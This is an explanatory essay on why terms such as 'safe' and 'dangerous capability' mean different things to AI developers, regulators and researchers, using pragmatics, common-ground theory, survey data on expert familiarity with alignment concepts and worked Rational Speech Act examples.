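# What "safe", "dangerous capability" and other AI safety terms mean to different people

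## Common ground, and how often speakers differ without noticing

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Most of its terms are ordinary English words. Companies, governments and researchers call systems "safe" or "misaligned", warn of "dangerous capabilities" and "catastrophic risk", and write these terms into company policies and statutes. People often mean different things by the same term because they make different assumptions about which harms count, what to compare a system with and how much evidence is enough.

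A developer who writes that a model (a trained AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot) "has no dangerous capabilities" may mean that, in tests for a few kinds of misuse, it stayed below limits the company had set in advance. A regulator may read the same sentence as a claim about every harm the law covers, including harms nobody tested for. A safety engineer trained on aircraft or chemical plants may find it incomplete, since the danger would depend on what the model controls and who supervises it. All three could accept the sentence, or reject it, without noticing that they understood it differently.

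Several kinds of organisation use these terms with one another. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Public AI institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test these models and study their risks. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, belong to neither group and test models or review developers' own tests. Developers publish two kinds of document that the others read closely. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. It usually names capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. A system card is a report, published with a model, on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

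### What words mean and what speakers mean

Pragmatics is the study of how context and reasoning about the speaker add to what words mean by convention. It owes much of its present form to the British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988), who distinguished what a sentence means in itself from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". By convention, the sentence means only that he has not been convicted so far, but many speakers would use it to mean that he has committed a crime and will probably be convicted.

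In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The second speaker has said nothing about prison except that the friend hasn't been there, but he may have implied that the friend is likely to give in to temptation, or that the colleagues are treacherous. Grice called something implied in this way an implicature.

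On Grice's account, listeners can work out implicatures because they assume that the speaker is cooperating. He spelled out that assumption in four groups of maxims. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the exchange requires and no more (Quantity), avoids saying what he believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for (Quality), is relevant (Relation), and is clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Suppose a driver says that she is low on petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a station around the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if he thought the station was closed, so she concludes that he thinks it is open. He can cancel this implicature without contradicting himself by adding "but I don't know whether it is open", but he can't so easily cancel part of the conventional meaning of his words.

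This test also works on the sentence about the model. A developer can write "this model has no dangerous capabilities, though we tested only for help with cyberattacks", which is awkward but not contradictory. It is therefore an implicature that the search was thorough. A reader who assumed the developer had looked for every serious danger relied on the maxim of Quality and on their own view of what counts as "adequate evidence".

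Even when a speaker says something outright, the conventional meanings of the words don't fully determine what the speaker means. In Grice's example, "He is in the grip of a vice", someone who knows English but not the circumstances cannot tell who "he" is, when the sentence was spoken, or whether the man has a bad habit or has part of his body caught in a tool. Similarly, someone who hears "dangerous" needs to know to whom, in whose hands, and compared with what.

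Grice also tried to define what it is for a speaker to mean something. When an oncoming driver flashes her headlights at you at night, she intends you to believe that your own lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because you recognise her intention. The third condition excludes cases such as Herod presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist. Herod wanted Salome to believe that John was dead and to see that he wanted this, but the head would have convinced her even if she hadn't recognised his intention. Philosophers have since disputed and revised the definition, but it shows how much a speaker has to assume about the listener. The driver relies on you to know what flashed headlights are for, and to know that she knows it.

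### What the parties take for granted

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker made common ground central to his account of conversation. Common ground is what the participants take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. Speakers rely on it when they choose their words and when they expect listeners to interpret those words in a certain way.

Information is common ground only when the people who have it also know that the others have it. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know that she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows, so Fred could not ask Barney "where shall we meet her?" and expect him to follow. He could if Betty had addressed one email to both of them. Two AI companies might likewise each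 decide privately to count only mass-casualty harms as "dangerous". Their usage would match, but neither could rely on that when reading the other's reports.

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, began with a simplified account in which common ground is just common belief. A proposition p is common belief in a group when everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end. A speaker presupposes p when she believes that p is common belief. Stalnaker pointed out that p is common belief exactly when every member of the group believes that it is. So if Alice presupposes p and Bob does not, p is not common belief, and Alice is mistaken about the common ground.

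Two speakers may not notice when they are wrong about what they both believe. In Stalnaker's model, a person who does not believe p always believes that she does not believe it. Common belief works differently. When p is not common belief in a group, the group may have no common belief that it isn't. Suppose a developer believes she and a regulator agree that "dangerous capability" refers to the thresholds in her company's framework, while the regulator believes they agree that it covers whatever the statute covers. Both are wrong about what they share, and they can talk for a long time without finding out.

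Listeners can repair some of these gaps through what the philosopher David Lewis named accommodation. Suppose Alice says, "I can't come to the meeting because I have to pick up my sister at the airport." Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he will normally just accept it. This works because the words "my sister" show him what Alice took for granted. But a listener who hears "no dangerous capabilities" can tell only that the speaker has some standard of danger in mind, not what that standard is.

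Theorists disagree about whether common ground requires an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, which is a strange thing to attribute to people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calculates that checking only the first four levels would mean checking 30 separate propositions for two people and over 11,000 for ten. Lewis proposed a way around this problem in 1969. On his account, a proposition p is common ground when some basis, such as an agreement made aloud, meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that the basis holds, the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and the basis indicates to everyone that p. Other theorists drop beliefs altogether and describe common ground as a set of commitments that people have towards one another.

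Lewis's version is the most useful for thinking about documents. A published definition of "dangerous capability" can serve as a basis for common ground only among people who have reason to think the others have also read it and draw the same conclusion from it.

### Professions and their words

The psychologist Herbert Clark divided common ground into two kinds. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have experienced together. Two colleagues who sat through the same test of a model last week can refer to "that failure on the third run" and understand each other. Communal common ground comes from membership of a community, such as dentists, French Canadians or electrical engineers. Once two strangers learn that they are both paediatricians, they can take for granted a large body of practice and expertise that they have never discussed.

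Members of each community also expect one another to know certain words. Doctors assume that other doctors know "infarction", and San Franciscans assume that their neighbours know where Noe Valley is. These words cause little trouble between communities, because outsiders notice at once that they do not understand them. Everyday words that also have a professional use cause more trouble.

People may use the word "hazard" in different senses without noticing. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, pointed out that toxicologists apply it to anything that could cause harm, however unlikely. Even water is a hazard in this sense, because drinking far too much of it can kill. Most other people use the word for things that are likely to hurt them. The three psychologists suggested that this difference led to a Californian ruling that sellers must warn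 customers about coffee. Toxicologists had classed coffee as a cancer hazard, and the psychologists guessed that the judge took this to mean it was dangerous to drink.

Kris De Meyer, a neuroscientist at University College London, has found the same problem between climate scientists and economists, as he told Simon Makin for Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words*. Economists in his workshops treat risk as something they can calculate by multiplying probabilities by losses. Climate scientists use "risk" for the bad consequences of climate change, many of which nobody can quantify. The scientists take a "conservative" risk estimate to be the least dramatic one, while the economists take it to be the one that allows for the worst case. When De Meyer plotted participants' answers on a graph, the two professions did not overlap.

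A trainer once gave a workshop group two coloured lenses, each for a different profession's sense of "risk", and asked them to keep in mind which applied as each person spoke. They managed it for about half an hour, and after two hours they had forgotten the difference. He was observing his own workshops, with no control group, but his observations suggest that people may forget a definition given once at the start of a meeting before the meeting ends.

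People talking face to face can catch misunderstandings by checking as they go, which psychologists call grounding. In one recorded conversation, Roger asked Nina whether she and her husband had a car. She was unsure of the phrase, so she repeated it back to him and answered only after he confirmed it. Writers cannot check this way, so a newspaper reporter has to guess what readers already know. Someone writing a system card has a harder task, because its readers include engineers, officials, journalists and rival companies, who do not share one communal common ground.

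### Counting the meanings of "finch"

Psychologists at Berkeley tried to measure how common differences of this kind are in everyday vocabulary. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports their two experiments on the names of ten animals and ten American politicians.

The first experiment had 1,799 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each participant was given one target word and saw 36 pairs drawn from the other nine names. For each pair, they chose the name more similar to the target, deciding for instance whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every pair came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

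The repetition let the researchers tell real differences from carelessness. Participants gave the same answer as before 88% of the time, while two different participants agreed 50% of the time on average.

The researchers then sorted the people who had judged the same word into clusters, using a statistical method that does not fix the number of clusters beforehand. The method balances two considerations. A grouping scores better if people within each cluster answered alike, after an allowance for the inconsistency that the repeated questions had revealed. It also scores better if it has few clusters. When n people fall into clusters of sizes x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₖ, the grouping starts with the probability

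(x₁ − 1)! × (x₂ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

For four people, this gives a probability of 6/24 to a single cluster of four and 1/24 to four clusters of one. The answers have to differ a good deal before the method puts people in separate clusters.

With samples approaching 100 people per word, Marti and colleagues still found between 5 and 13 clusters of people for the animals and between 9 and 19 for the politicians. A sample will miss rare variants, so they used a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. In its basic form, the formula adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of clusters observed, where f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. If many clusters contain a single person, the sample probably missed many more. The researchers concluded that at least ten to thirty measurably different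 variants exist even for common nouns. The chance that two randomly chosen people share a variant was between 14% and 70% for animals, depending on the word, and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

The second experiment produced similar numbers with a different method. A thousand new participants answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. The clustering gave 6 to 11 variants for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

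Participants had little idea that they differed. Across most of the range of actual agreement, they guessed that about two thirds of other people would agree with them. Even those who gave an answer almost nobody else gave tended to believe they were in the majority. Their guesses were higher for the questions with the most agreement, which shows that they were paying attention to the task.

How much this shows about word meaning is debatable. The experiments measured what people associate with a word, which can differ without changing what they apply it to. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin may still identify the same birds as finches. Marti and colleagues noted that a dispute over whether a politician is "interesting" could come from different senses of "interesting". The study also covered everyday nouns and famous names, but no technical terms.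 Professional training might bring colleagues' understanding of a term closer together than this, while moving it further from everyone else's.

The 2019 experiment by Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd is closer to the vocabulary of AI safety, because it did test what people apply words to. The researchers asked 104 participants to sort phrases, such as "Preventing you from drinking soda", under one of two opposite words. One of the pairs was "safety" and "danger". They estimated that people held about five distinct concepts for each word, including "safety", and again most participants overestimated how many others would agree with them. The researchers chose borderline phrases that were likely to divide people, so the result is closer to an upper bound on disagreement than to a typical level. But arguments about whether an AI system is safe also tend to concern borderline cases, so the upper bound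 may be the relevant figure for them.

### What AI specialists have in common

A survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some reason to doubt that people who work on AI share more background than strangers judging penguins. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with eight concepts on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table leaves out two elementary machine-learning concepts that almost everyone knew.

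| Concept | Rough meaning | Had never, or only, heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | how to ensure that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
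| Coherent extrapolated volition | a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimization | training a model by making its average error on the data as small as possible | 43% |
| Markov random fields | a way of representing how many variables depend on one another | 41% |

In Field's detailed results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but the abstract gives that figure as the share who had heard of it.

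Given these figures, a speaker at a machine-learning conference cannot treat "instrumental convergence" as communal common ground. A speaker at an AI safety workshop should be almost as careful with "Markov random fields", because the safety researchers in the sample knew the harder machine-learning concepts less well than their colleagues did. The sample is small, and only about one in ten of those invited took part. Field thought that people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to respond. If so, the wider profession is less familiar with safety terms than the table suggests.

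Respondents who knew AI safety concepts tended to be less sceptical about the risks. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field inferred that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the literature. The influence could equally run the other way, since people who see little danger have little reason to read about it. The correlations were also modest (−0.23 between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated).

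Field asked people to rate their own familiarity with each term but did not check what they took it to mean, so two respondents who both answered "know it well" could have had different things in mind. The survey's terms also sound technical. A researcher who has never met "scalable oversight" will notice the gap and can ask about it, whereas "safe" and "dangerous" are familiar words that people can understand differently without noticing.

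## How a listener works out what "dangerous" means

"Dangerous" is a gradable adjective, like "tall" or "expensive". Some things are more dangerous than others, and the word applies to those that are dangerous enough to reach a cut-off. Speakers rarely say where their cut-off is, so a listener who hears the word has to work out both the cut-off and how dangerous the thing is.

For many other words, the context settles what the speaker leaves out. *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a park ranger in Indiana who asks a visitor "Are you a resident?" to decide which fee to charge. The visitor knows she means a resident of Indiana. But now suppose he goes to a garden shop for a pole to support a small tree. The shop has poles of every length from 1 to 3 metres, in one-centimetre steps, each labelled with its length. He will call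 some of them long and others not long, and he will hesitate over the rest. Measuring those again wouldn't help, because he already knows their exact length and is unsure only where "long" begins.

### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's account of conversation into a calculation. A literal listener goes only by what sentences conventionally mean, and a speaker chooses her words with that listener in mind. A pragmatic listener then infers what the speaker probably meant from her words.

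Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, explains the steps with an example about four cookies. Alex may have eaten from none to four of them. Before the listener hears anything, he gives each number a probability of 20%, and these probabilities are his prior. The speaker can say that Alex ate none, some or all of the cookies.

The literal listener follows this rule:

L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if u is true in m, and 0 otherwise

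Here u is the utterance, m is a possible state of the world, and P(m) is the prior probability of m. The upright bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener scales his numbers to add up to 1. He rules out every state in which the sentence would be false and keeps the others in their old proportions. "Alex ate some of the cookies" is literally true even if Alex ate all of them, so a literal listener who hears it gives 25% each to one, two, three and four cookies. Degen points out that nobody claims such listeners exist; they are only a starting point for the calculation.

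The speaker follows this rule:

S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])

Under this formula, a speaker who wants to convey m prefers sentences that would make the literal listener more confident of m and that take less effort to say. The rationality parameter, α, sets how reliably she picks the best sentence. At zero she picks at random, and the higher α is, the more reliable she becomes. When α is 1 and effort is ignored, she uses each sentence in proportion to the probability the literal listener would give m after hearing it. If Alex ate all four cookies, "all" would make the literal listener certain of it, while "some" would leave him at 25%. She is therefore four times as likely to say "all" as "some", or 80% against 20%.

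The speaker never says anything literally false (Grice's maxim of Quality), prefers informative sentences (Quantity), and avoids needless effort (part of Manner).

The pragmatic listener reasons about this speaker:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities using evidence. For each state, the listener estimates how likely the speaker would have been to say this if that state were true, then multiplies the estimate by his prior probability of that state. When he hears "some", he gives 31% each to one, two and three cookies but only 6% to four, because a speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would probably have said so. He has drawn the implicature "not all" only to a degree, whereas on the traditional account a listener either draws an implicature or does not.

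### Adding the cut-off

In the cookie example, both people know exactly what "all" and "some" mean. In 2013 the linguist Daniel Lassiter and Goodman extended the model to adjectives whose cut-off the listener doesn't know. They treated the cut-off as one more unknown for him to infer. Write d for the degree of danger and θ (the Greek letter theta) for the cut-off, so that "it is dangerous" is true when d is at least θ. The rules become:

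L₀(d | u, θ) ∝ P(d) if u is true of d at cut-off θ, and 0 otherwise

S₁(u | d, θ) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(d | u, θ) − cost(u)])

L₁(d, θ | u) ∝ S₁(u | d, θ) × P(d) × P(θ)

The literal listener and the speaker reason as before, taking the cut-off as fixed. The pragmatic listener does not know the cut-off, so he considers every combination of a degree and a cut-off. He weighs each combination by how likely a speaker would be to use the word in that case, and by how likely he thought that degree and cut-off were beforehand. Lassiter and Goodman gave every cut-off the same prior probability, so the listener starts with no opinion about where it is.

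He can still learn something about it. If "long" applied to three quarters of the poles in a shop, a speaker would tell her listener little by using the word, so she would have less reason to use it. If it applied to only one pole in a hundred, she could rarely use it. A listener who hears the word therefore tends to favour cut-offs between these extremes and concludes that the pole is much longer than average.

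*Vagueness*, a chapter of an online textbook on these models, applies the same rules to the word "expensive". It also covers a version in which the listener has to infer what the speaker is comparing the thing with. If someone says that John is a basketball player and that he is tall, listeners probably take her to mean tall for a person. If she says he is a gymnast, they may take her to mean tall for a gymnast, and picture a man shorter than average. Similarly, a listener who hears that an AI model is "dangerous" has to consider whether the speaker means dangerous for a chatbot or dangerous by the standards of weapons and poisons.

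### An illustration with two listeners

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an AI model has one of four levels of danger, from 0 (none) to 3 (extreme). The cut-off for "dangerous" is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The speaker knows the level and has her own cut-off, and she can say "it is dangerous" or stay silent. The rationality parameter is 1, and there is no penalty for speaking.

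Listener A thinks AI models are mostly harmless and assigns prior probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 to levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Listener B is more worried and assigns 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30 to the same levels.

Silence is compatible with every level, so it would leave a literal listener with his prior, P(d). "Dangerous" would rule out the levels below the cut-off and raise each of the others to P(d) divided by P(level ≥ θ), the total prior probability of the levels at or above the cut-off. The speaker chooses between the two in proportion to these numbers. P(d) cancels out, and whenever "dangerous" is true she says it with probability

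1 / (1 + P(level ≥ θ))

A listener learns more from the word when it was less likely to apply, so a speaker uses it more readily. With A's prior, the probability that she uses the word when it applies is 1/1.30 = 0.77 for a cut-off of 1, 1/1.10 = 0.91 for a cut-off of 2 and 1/1.02 = 0.98 for a cut-off of 3.

Listener A now adds up the ways in which the speaker could have come to say "dangerous":

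- Level 1 counts as dangerous only if the cut-off is 1, which gives 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.154.
- Level 2 counts if the cut-off is 1 or 2, which gives 0.08 × (0.77 + 0.91) = 0.134.
- Level 3 counts at any cut-off, which gives 0.02 × (0.77 + 0.91 + 0.98) = 0.053.

After scaling, these numbers become 45%, 39% and 16%. The same steps with B's prior give 9%, 40% and 51%.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
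|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before hearing anything | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| A, after "dangerous" | 0% | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| A, after "dangerous, meaning level 2 or above" | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| B, before hearing anything | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B, after "dangerous" | 0% | 9% | 40% | 51% |
| B, after "dangerous, meaning level 2 or above" | 0% | 0% | 57% | 43% |

Both listeners heard the same word, trusted the speaker and reasoned in the same way, but A thinks level 1 is the most likely and B thinks level 3 is. They also interpret the word differently. A now gives the lowest cut-off a 68% probability and the highest 6%, while B gives them 42% and 21%. If A and B discussed how worried to be, each could quote the speaker in support of their own view.

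If the speaker adds that she means level 2 or above, part of this difference disappears. Both listeners now agree on what she said, and both rule out level 1. They still disagree about how likely level 3 is, because they disagreed before she spoke and only evidence about the AI model itself could bring them closer.

These results don't depend much on the assumption that speaking has no cost. The textbook chapter sets the cost at 1. With that cost, A would give levels 1, 2 and 3 about 42%, 41% and 17%, and B would give them 9%, 38% and 53%.

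*Comments on "Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention"* (Égré, 2021) also notes that speaker and listener can be assumed to share the same prior, which makes it part of their common ground. A and B each assume that the speaker's prior matches their own, and since their priors differ, at least one of them is wrong. Correcting the mistake would change little. If B learned that the speaker shared A's prior, B would still give levels 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 9%, 41% and 49%, because these depend mostly on B's own expectations about AI models.

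The example also assumes that the speaker knows the level of danger, which developers and regulators often don't. *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2016) describes a more general version in which the speaker has seen some evidence, or none, and chooses her words by averaging over the states that the evidence leaves open. The listener then has to infer how much she knows as well as what she found.

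### Strict and loose uses

So far the listener has had no idea where the cut-off might be, but many linguists think the conventions of the language set it for some adjectives. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally (2005) distinguished adjectives with a relative standard, which depends on the context, from those with an absolute one, and open scales from closed ones. "Long" has an open scale because there is no greatest length, and how long a thing must be to count as long varies from knives to ropes. "Straight" and "bent" have a scale that ends at zero bend. Strictly speaking, a pole is straight if it has no bend and bent if it has any.

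Linguists class "safe" and "dangerous" as absolute adjectives. A simple test is whether "completely" or "slightly" sounds natural in front of the adjective. People say "completely straight" and "slightly bent", but "completely long" is odd, and "slightly long" makes sense only if it means slightly too long. "Completely safe" and "slightly dangerous" both sound natural. "Safe" tends to mean no danger at all, and "dangerous" tends to mean any danger, however small. In this strict sense, almost nothing is safe, and water is dangerous for the same reason that toxicologists call it a hazard.

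People often use absolute adjectives such as "empty" and "straight" loosely. Xiang and colleagues imagine a theatre owner who complains to a band's manager that the theatre was empty, when a few people had come. Nobody would object, but the same answer would badly mislead a detective who asked whether a suspect might have been in the audience that night. Similarly, a bar owner can call a slightly bent pool cue straight, but an engineer can't say that of an equally bent axle for a sensitive machine. Someone who tells a friend that a chatbot is safe for help with letters may be speaking as loosely as the bar owner. A hospital that wants to use the chatbot to check drug doses needs "safe" to be meant as strictly as the engineer means "straight".

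In the illustration, a cut-off of 1 is the strict sense of "dangerous", and cut-offs of 2 and 3 are looser ones. If A and B both knew that the speaker was using the word strictly, A would assign probabilities of 67%, 27% and 7% to levels 1, 2 and 3, and B would assign 22%, 44% and 33%. With a shared convention, they would agree on what she meant but still disagree about the world.

Lassiter and Goodman argued, without appealing to such conventions, that strict readings come from people's priors. Most poles people see are straight or nearly straight, so listeners infer a cut-off for "straight" close to the end of the scale. The illustration shows a similar effect. A expects most AI models to be harmless and so leans heavily towards the lowest cut-off for "dangerous", while B expects more danger and leans towards it much less. If a convention fixes the cut-off, A and B should both understand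 the word strictly, whatever they expect of AI models.

### Testing the model on pictures

Xiang and colleagues compared these two approaches in three experiments with native English speakers, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. They separated the question of when a sentence such as "it is bent" is true from the question of what a listener learns about the object by hearing it.

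The materials were 48 sets of five pictures. Each set showed the same thing with more or less of some property, such as five candles of increasing height. Half of the sets showed everyday objects, such as nails and pillows, and half showed geometric shapes. The researchers later matched each set with two opposite adjectives. Some adjectives were relative ("tall", "thick"). Others were absolute and applied strictly only at the top of their scale ("straight", "empty", "closed"), as "safe" does. The rest applied strictly to anything above zero ("bent", "open", "spotted"), as "dangerous" does. The words did not include "safe" or "dangerous".

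In the first experiment, 97 people chose the "most likely" of the five pictures in each set. The researchers used the share of people who chose each picture as an estimate of the prior. In the second, 116 people saw a sentence such as "It is striped" and ticked every picture it appropriately described, which served as a measure of truth. In the third, 135 people read that a speaker had seen, say, a candle and called it tall. They then picked the picture that best matched their guess about what she had seen.

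The answers in the second experiment largely followed the conventions linguists describe. People rarely accepted words like "straight" for anything short of the last picture, and they accepted words like "bent" for most pictures beyond the first. For relative adjectives, acceptance rose gradually along the scale. In the third experiment, people who heard "bent" or a similar word spread their guesses over all the pictures that showed some of the property, most often choosing ones around the middle. People would call a barely bent nail bent, but they tended to expect more of a bend when someone else used the word.

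The researchers then used the priors from the first experiment in Lassiter and Goodman's model and in a rival model by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke. In the rival model, a cut-off is a convention that a community has adopted because it helps listeners work out what speakers mean. To predict whether people would judge a sentence about a picture true, the researchers assumed that the probability of people accepting it equals the probability that the cut-off lies at or below the degree shown. The table gives the share of the variation in people's answers that each model explained (R², where 1 is a perfect fit), as reported in the published version of Xiang and colleagues' paper.

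| Adjectives | Truth: Lassiter and Goodman | Truth: Qing and Franke | What listeners learn: Lassiter and Goodman | What listeners learn: Qing and Franke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Like "straight" | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Like "bent" | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Relative | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Overall, both models predicted what listeners learn from a sentence better than they predicted whether people would accept it as true. In Lassiter and Goodman's model, this difference is large for words like "straight". The model predicts that people will accept "straight" for poles with some bend, much as they accept "long" for poles of middling length, but people mostly don't accept "straight" for such poles. The researchers also tried predicting judgements of truth from how likely a speaker would be to use the word, and this method had the same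 weakness.

The general result does not hold for every kind of word, though. "Dangerous" belongs to the same group as "bent", and for words in this group Lassiter and Goodman's model predicted judgments of truth better than it predicted what listeners learn. Neither model accounted for even 60% of the variation in what people learned from these words. The illustration with A and B applies Lassiter and Goodman's model to a word of this kind. It shows how two priors can give one word different meanings, but its percentages are not a forecast of what real listeners would conclude.

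In a draft of their paper, Xiang and colleagues concluded that the models would do better if they included conventions about cut-offs. They used people's judgements of truth to estimate where people placed each cut-off, then put those cut-offs into Qing and Franke's model, either alone or mixed with the original ones. A statistical comparison in the draft favoured the mixture overall, although they warned that very small probabilities might have inflated some of the figures. They were more cautious in the published version, where they called the exercise a preliminary exploration. Measured by R², neither new model outperformed the original, and for words like "bent" both did worse (0.19 and 0.32, against 0.58). The added cut-offs also came from the judgements of truth, so their agreement with those judgements isn't independent evidence for them. The experiments give good reason to think that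 conventions guide what people accept as true, but they don't show how to combine those conventions with reasoning about the speaker.

The priors are uncertain too. When the researchers had people rate every picture on a sliding scale instead of choosing the likeliest, the resulting priors were nearly flat and did not differ between shapes and objects or between kinds of adjective. The researchers kept the first method because its results varied as they had expected.

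Even so, the experiments count against the view that conventions alone determine how people interpret these words. People accepted words like "bent" more readily for geometric shapes than for everyday objects, perhaps because they expect an arrow in a textbook to be perfectly straight, but not a nail. If "dangerous" works the same way, people who regard some risk as normal for a technology will need to see more risk before they call it dangerous.

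### Deference to experts

Some philosophers would object that what a listener infers has little to do with what a word means. Hilary Putnam admitted in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms and not to beeches, because he relied on others in his community who could tell them apart. Tyler Burge imagined a patient who tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge concluded that the patient had held a false belief about arthritis, rather than using the word in a private sense. On this view, when an official uses an expert term, it means what the experts mean by it, even if neither she nor her audience knows what that is.

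Bergen and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. In their model, speaker and listener begin unsure of what their words literally mean, and partly settle the meaning by reasoning about each other. Karen Lewis (2022), in *Metasemantics without semantic intentions*, argues that a salient comparison class, rather than the speaker's intentions, sets the standard for words like "tall" and "expensive".

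Much of this dispute comes from confusing the two questions that Xiang and colleagues separated. Putnam and Burge asked what makes a sentence true, while the Rational Speech Act model mainly concerns what a listener learns from it. The doctor in Burge's example knows that the patient's sentence is false, but still learns from it that the patient's thigh hurts. An explanation of how he learns this has to describe his reasoning about the patient, regardless of who determines the meaning of "arthritis".

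The model can also represent deference as a prior over cut-offs. A listener who knows which published standard the speaker relies on, and has read it, will put all his probability on the standard's cut-off. He is in the same position as A and B after the speaker told them she meant level 2 or above. If he knows she relies on some standard but hasn't read it, the standard may fix the meaning of her word, but he is no better at interpreting it.

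The objection is strongest for technical terms on which the experts agree, as botanists do about elms, but "dangerous" is an everyday word. People rely on experts to tell them whether a mushroom is dangerous, but not usually to tell them what "dangerous" means. With AI it is also unclear whom to ask, since machine-learning researchers, security officials and safety engineers could all claim to be the experts. In Field's survey, a third of the respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it.

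### Speakers with something to gain

Bergen and colleagues' model also assumes that speaker and listener share the goal of bringing the listener's beliefs as close as possible to the speaker's. But a company that sells an AI model gains if customers think it harmless, and a campaigner for stricter laws gains if legislators think it dangerous, so either may choose words to persuade rather than to share what they believe.

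A listener can allow for this by treating the speaker's motives as unknown, like the cut-off. Suppose A and B each think there is a 10% chance the speaker is an alarmist, who would say "dangerous" whatever the level. A expects a cooperative speaker to say it only about 11% of the time. When A hears the word, A's probability that the speaker is an alarmist rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11), or about a half, and A gives a 35% probability to there being no danger at all. B expects a cooperative speaker to say "dangerous" 37% of the time, so B's probability of an alarmist rises only to 23%. B gives a 2% probability to there being no danger.

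The model can therefore account for speakers who don't cooperate, but only by adding another prior on which listeners may differ. In this example, the listener who expected little danger also becomes more suspicious of the person who warned of it. Similarly, if a listener is certain that a company would never call its own product dangerous, the company's silence should leave his prior unchanged.

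A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false if the listener is unsure where the cut-off is. A company might call a model "safe" by a loose standard, expect customers to understand the word strictly, and say it meant the loose sense if someone complained. Stating the cut-off makes this harder, because an outside evaluator can then test the model against it. Other speakers may be using the word to argue for where its cut-off should be, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation. The picture experiments can't show how listeners handle either case, because the speakers in those experiments had nothing to gain.

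## "Safe" in safety engineering, in AI research and in company documents

A listener who hears "dangerous" or "safe" has to work out where the speaker's cut-off is. "Safe" also leaves open who might come to harm and from what. In *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities*, the cognitive scientists Fauconnier and Turner (2002) gave three examples that could describe a child digging on a beach: "The child is safe," "The beach is safe" and "The shovel is safe." The first would normally mean that nothing is likely to hurt the child. The second would mean that the beach is unlikely to hurt the child, and has nothing to do with damage to the beach. The third could mean that the shovel is too blunt to cut anyone, or that someone has put it out of reach of the tide. Fauconnier and Turner concluded that "safe" prompts the listener to imagine a danger that suits the noun and the situation,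 and to understand that the speaker is ruling it out. On this view, the word does not assign a property to a thing.

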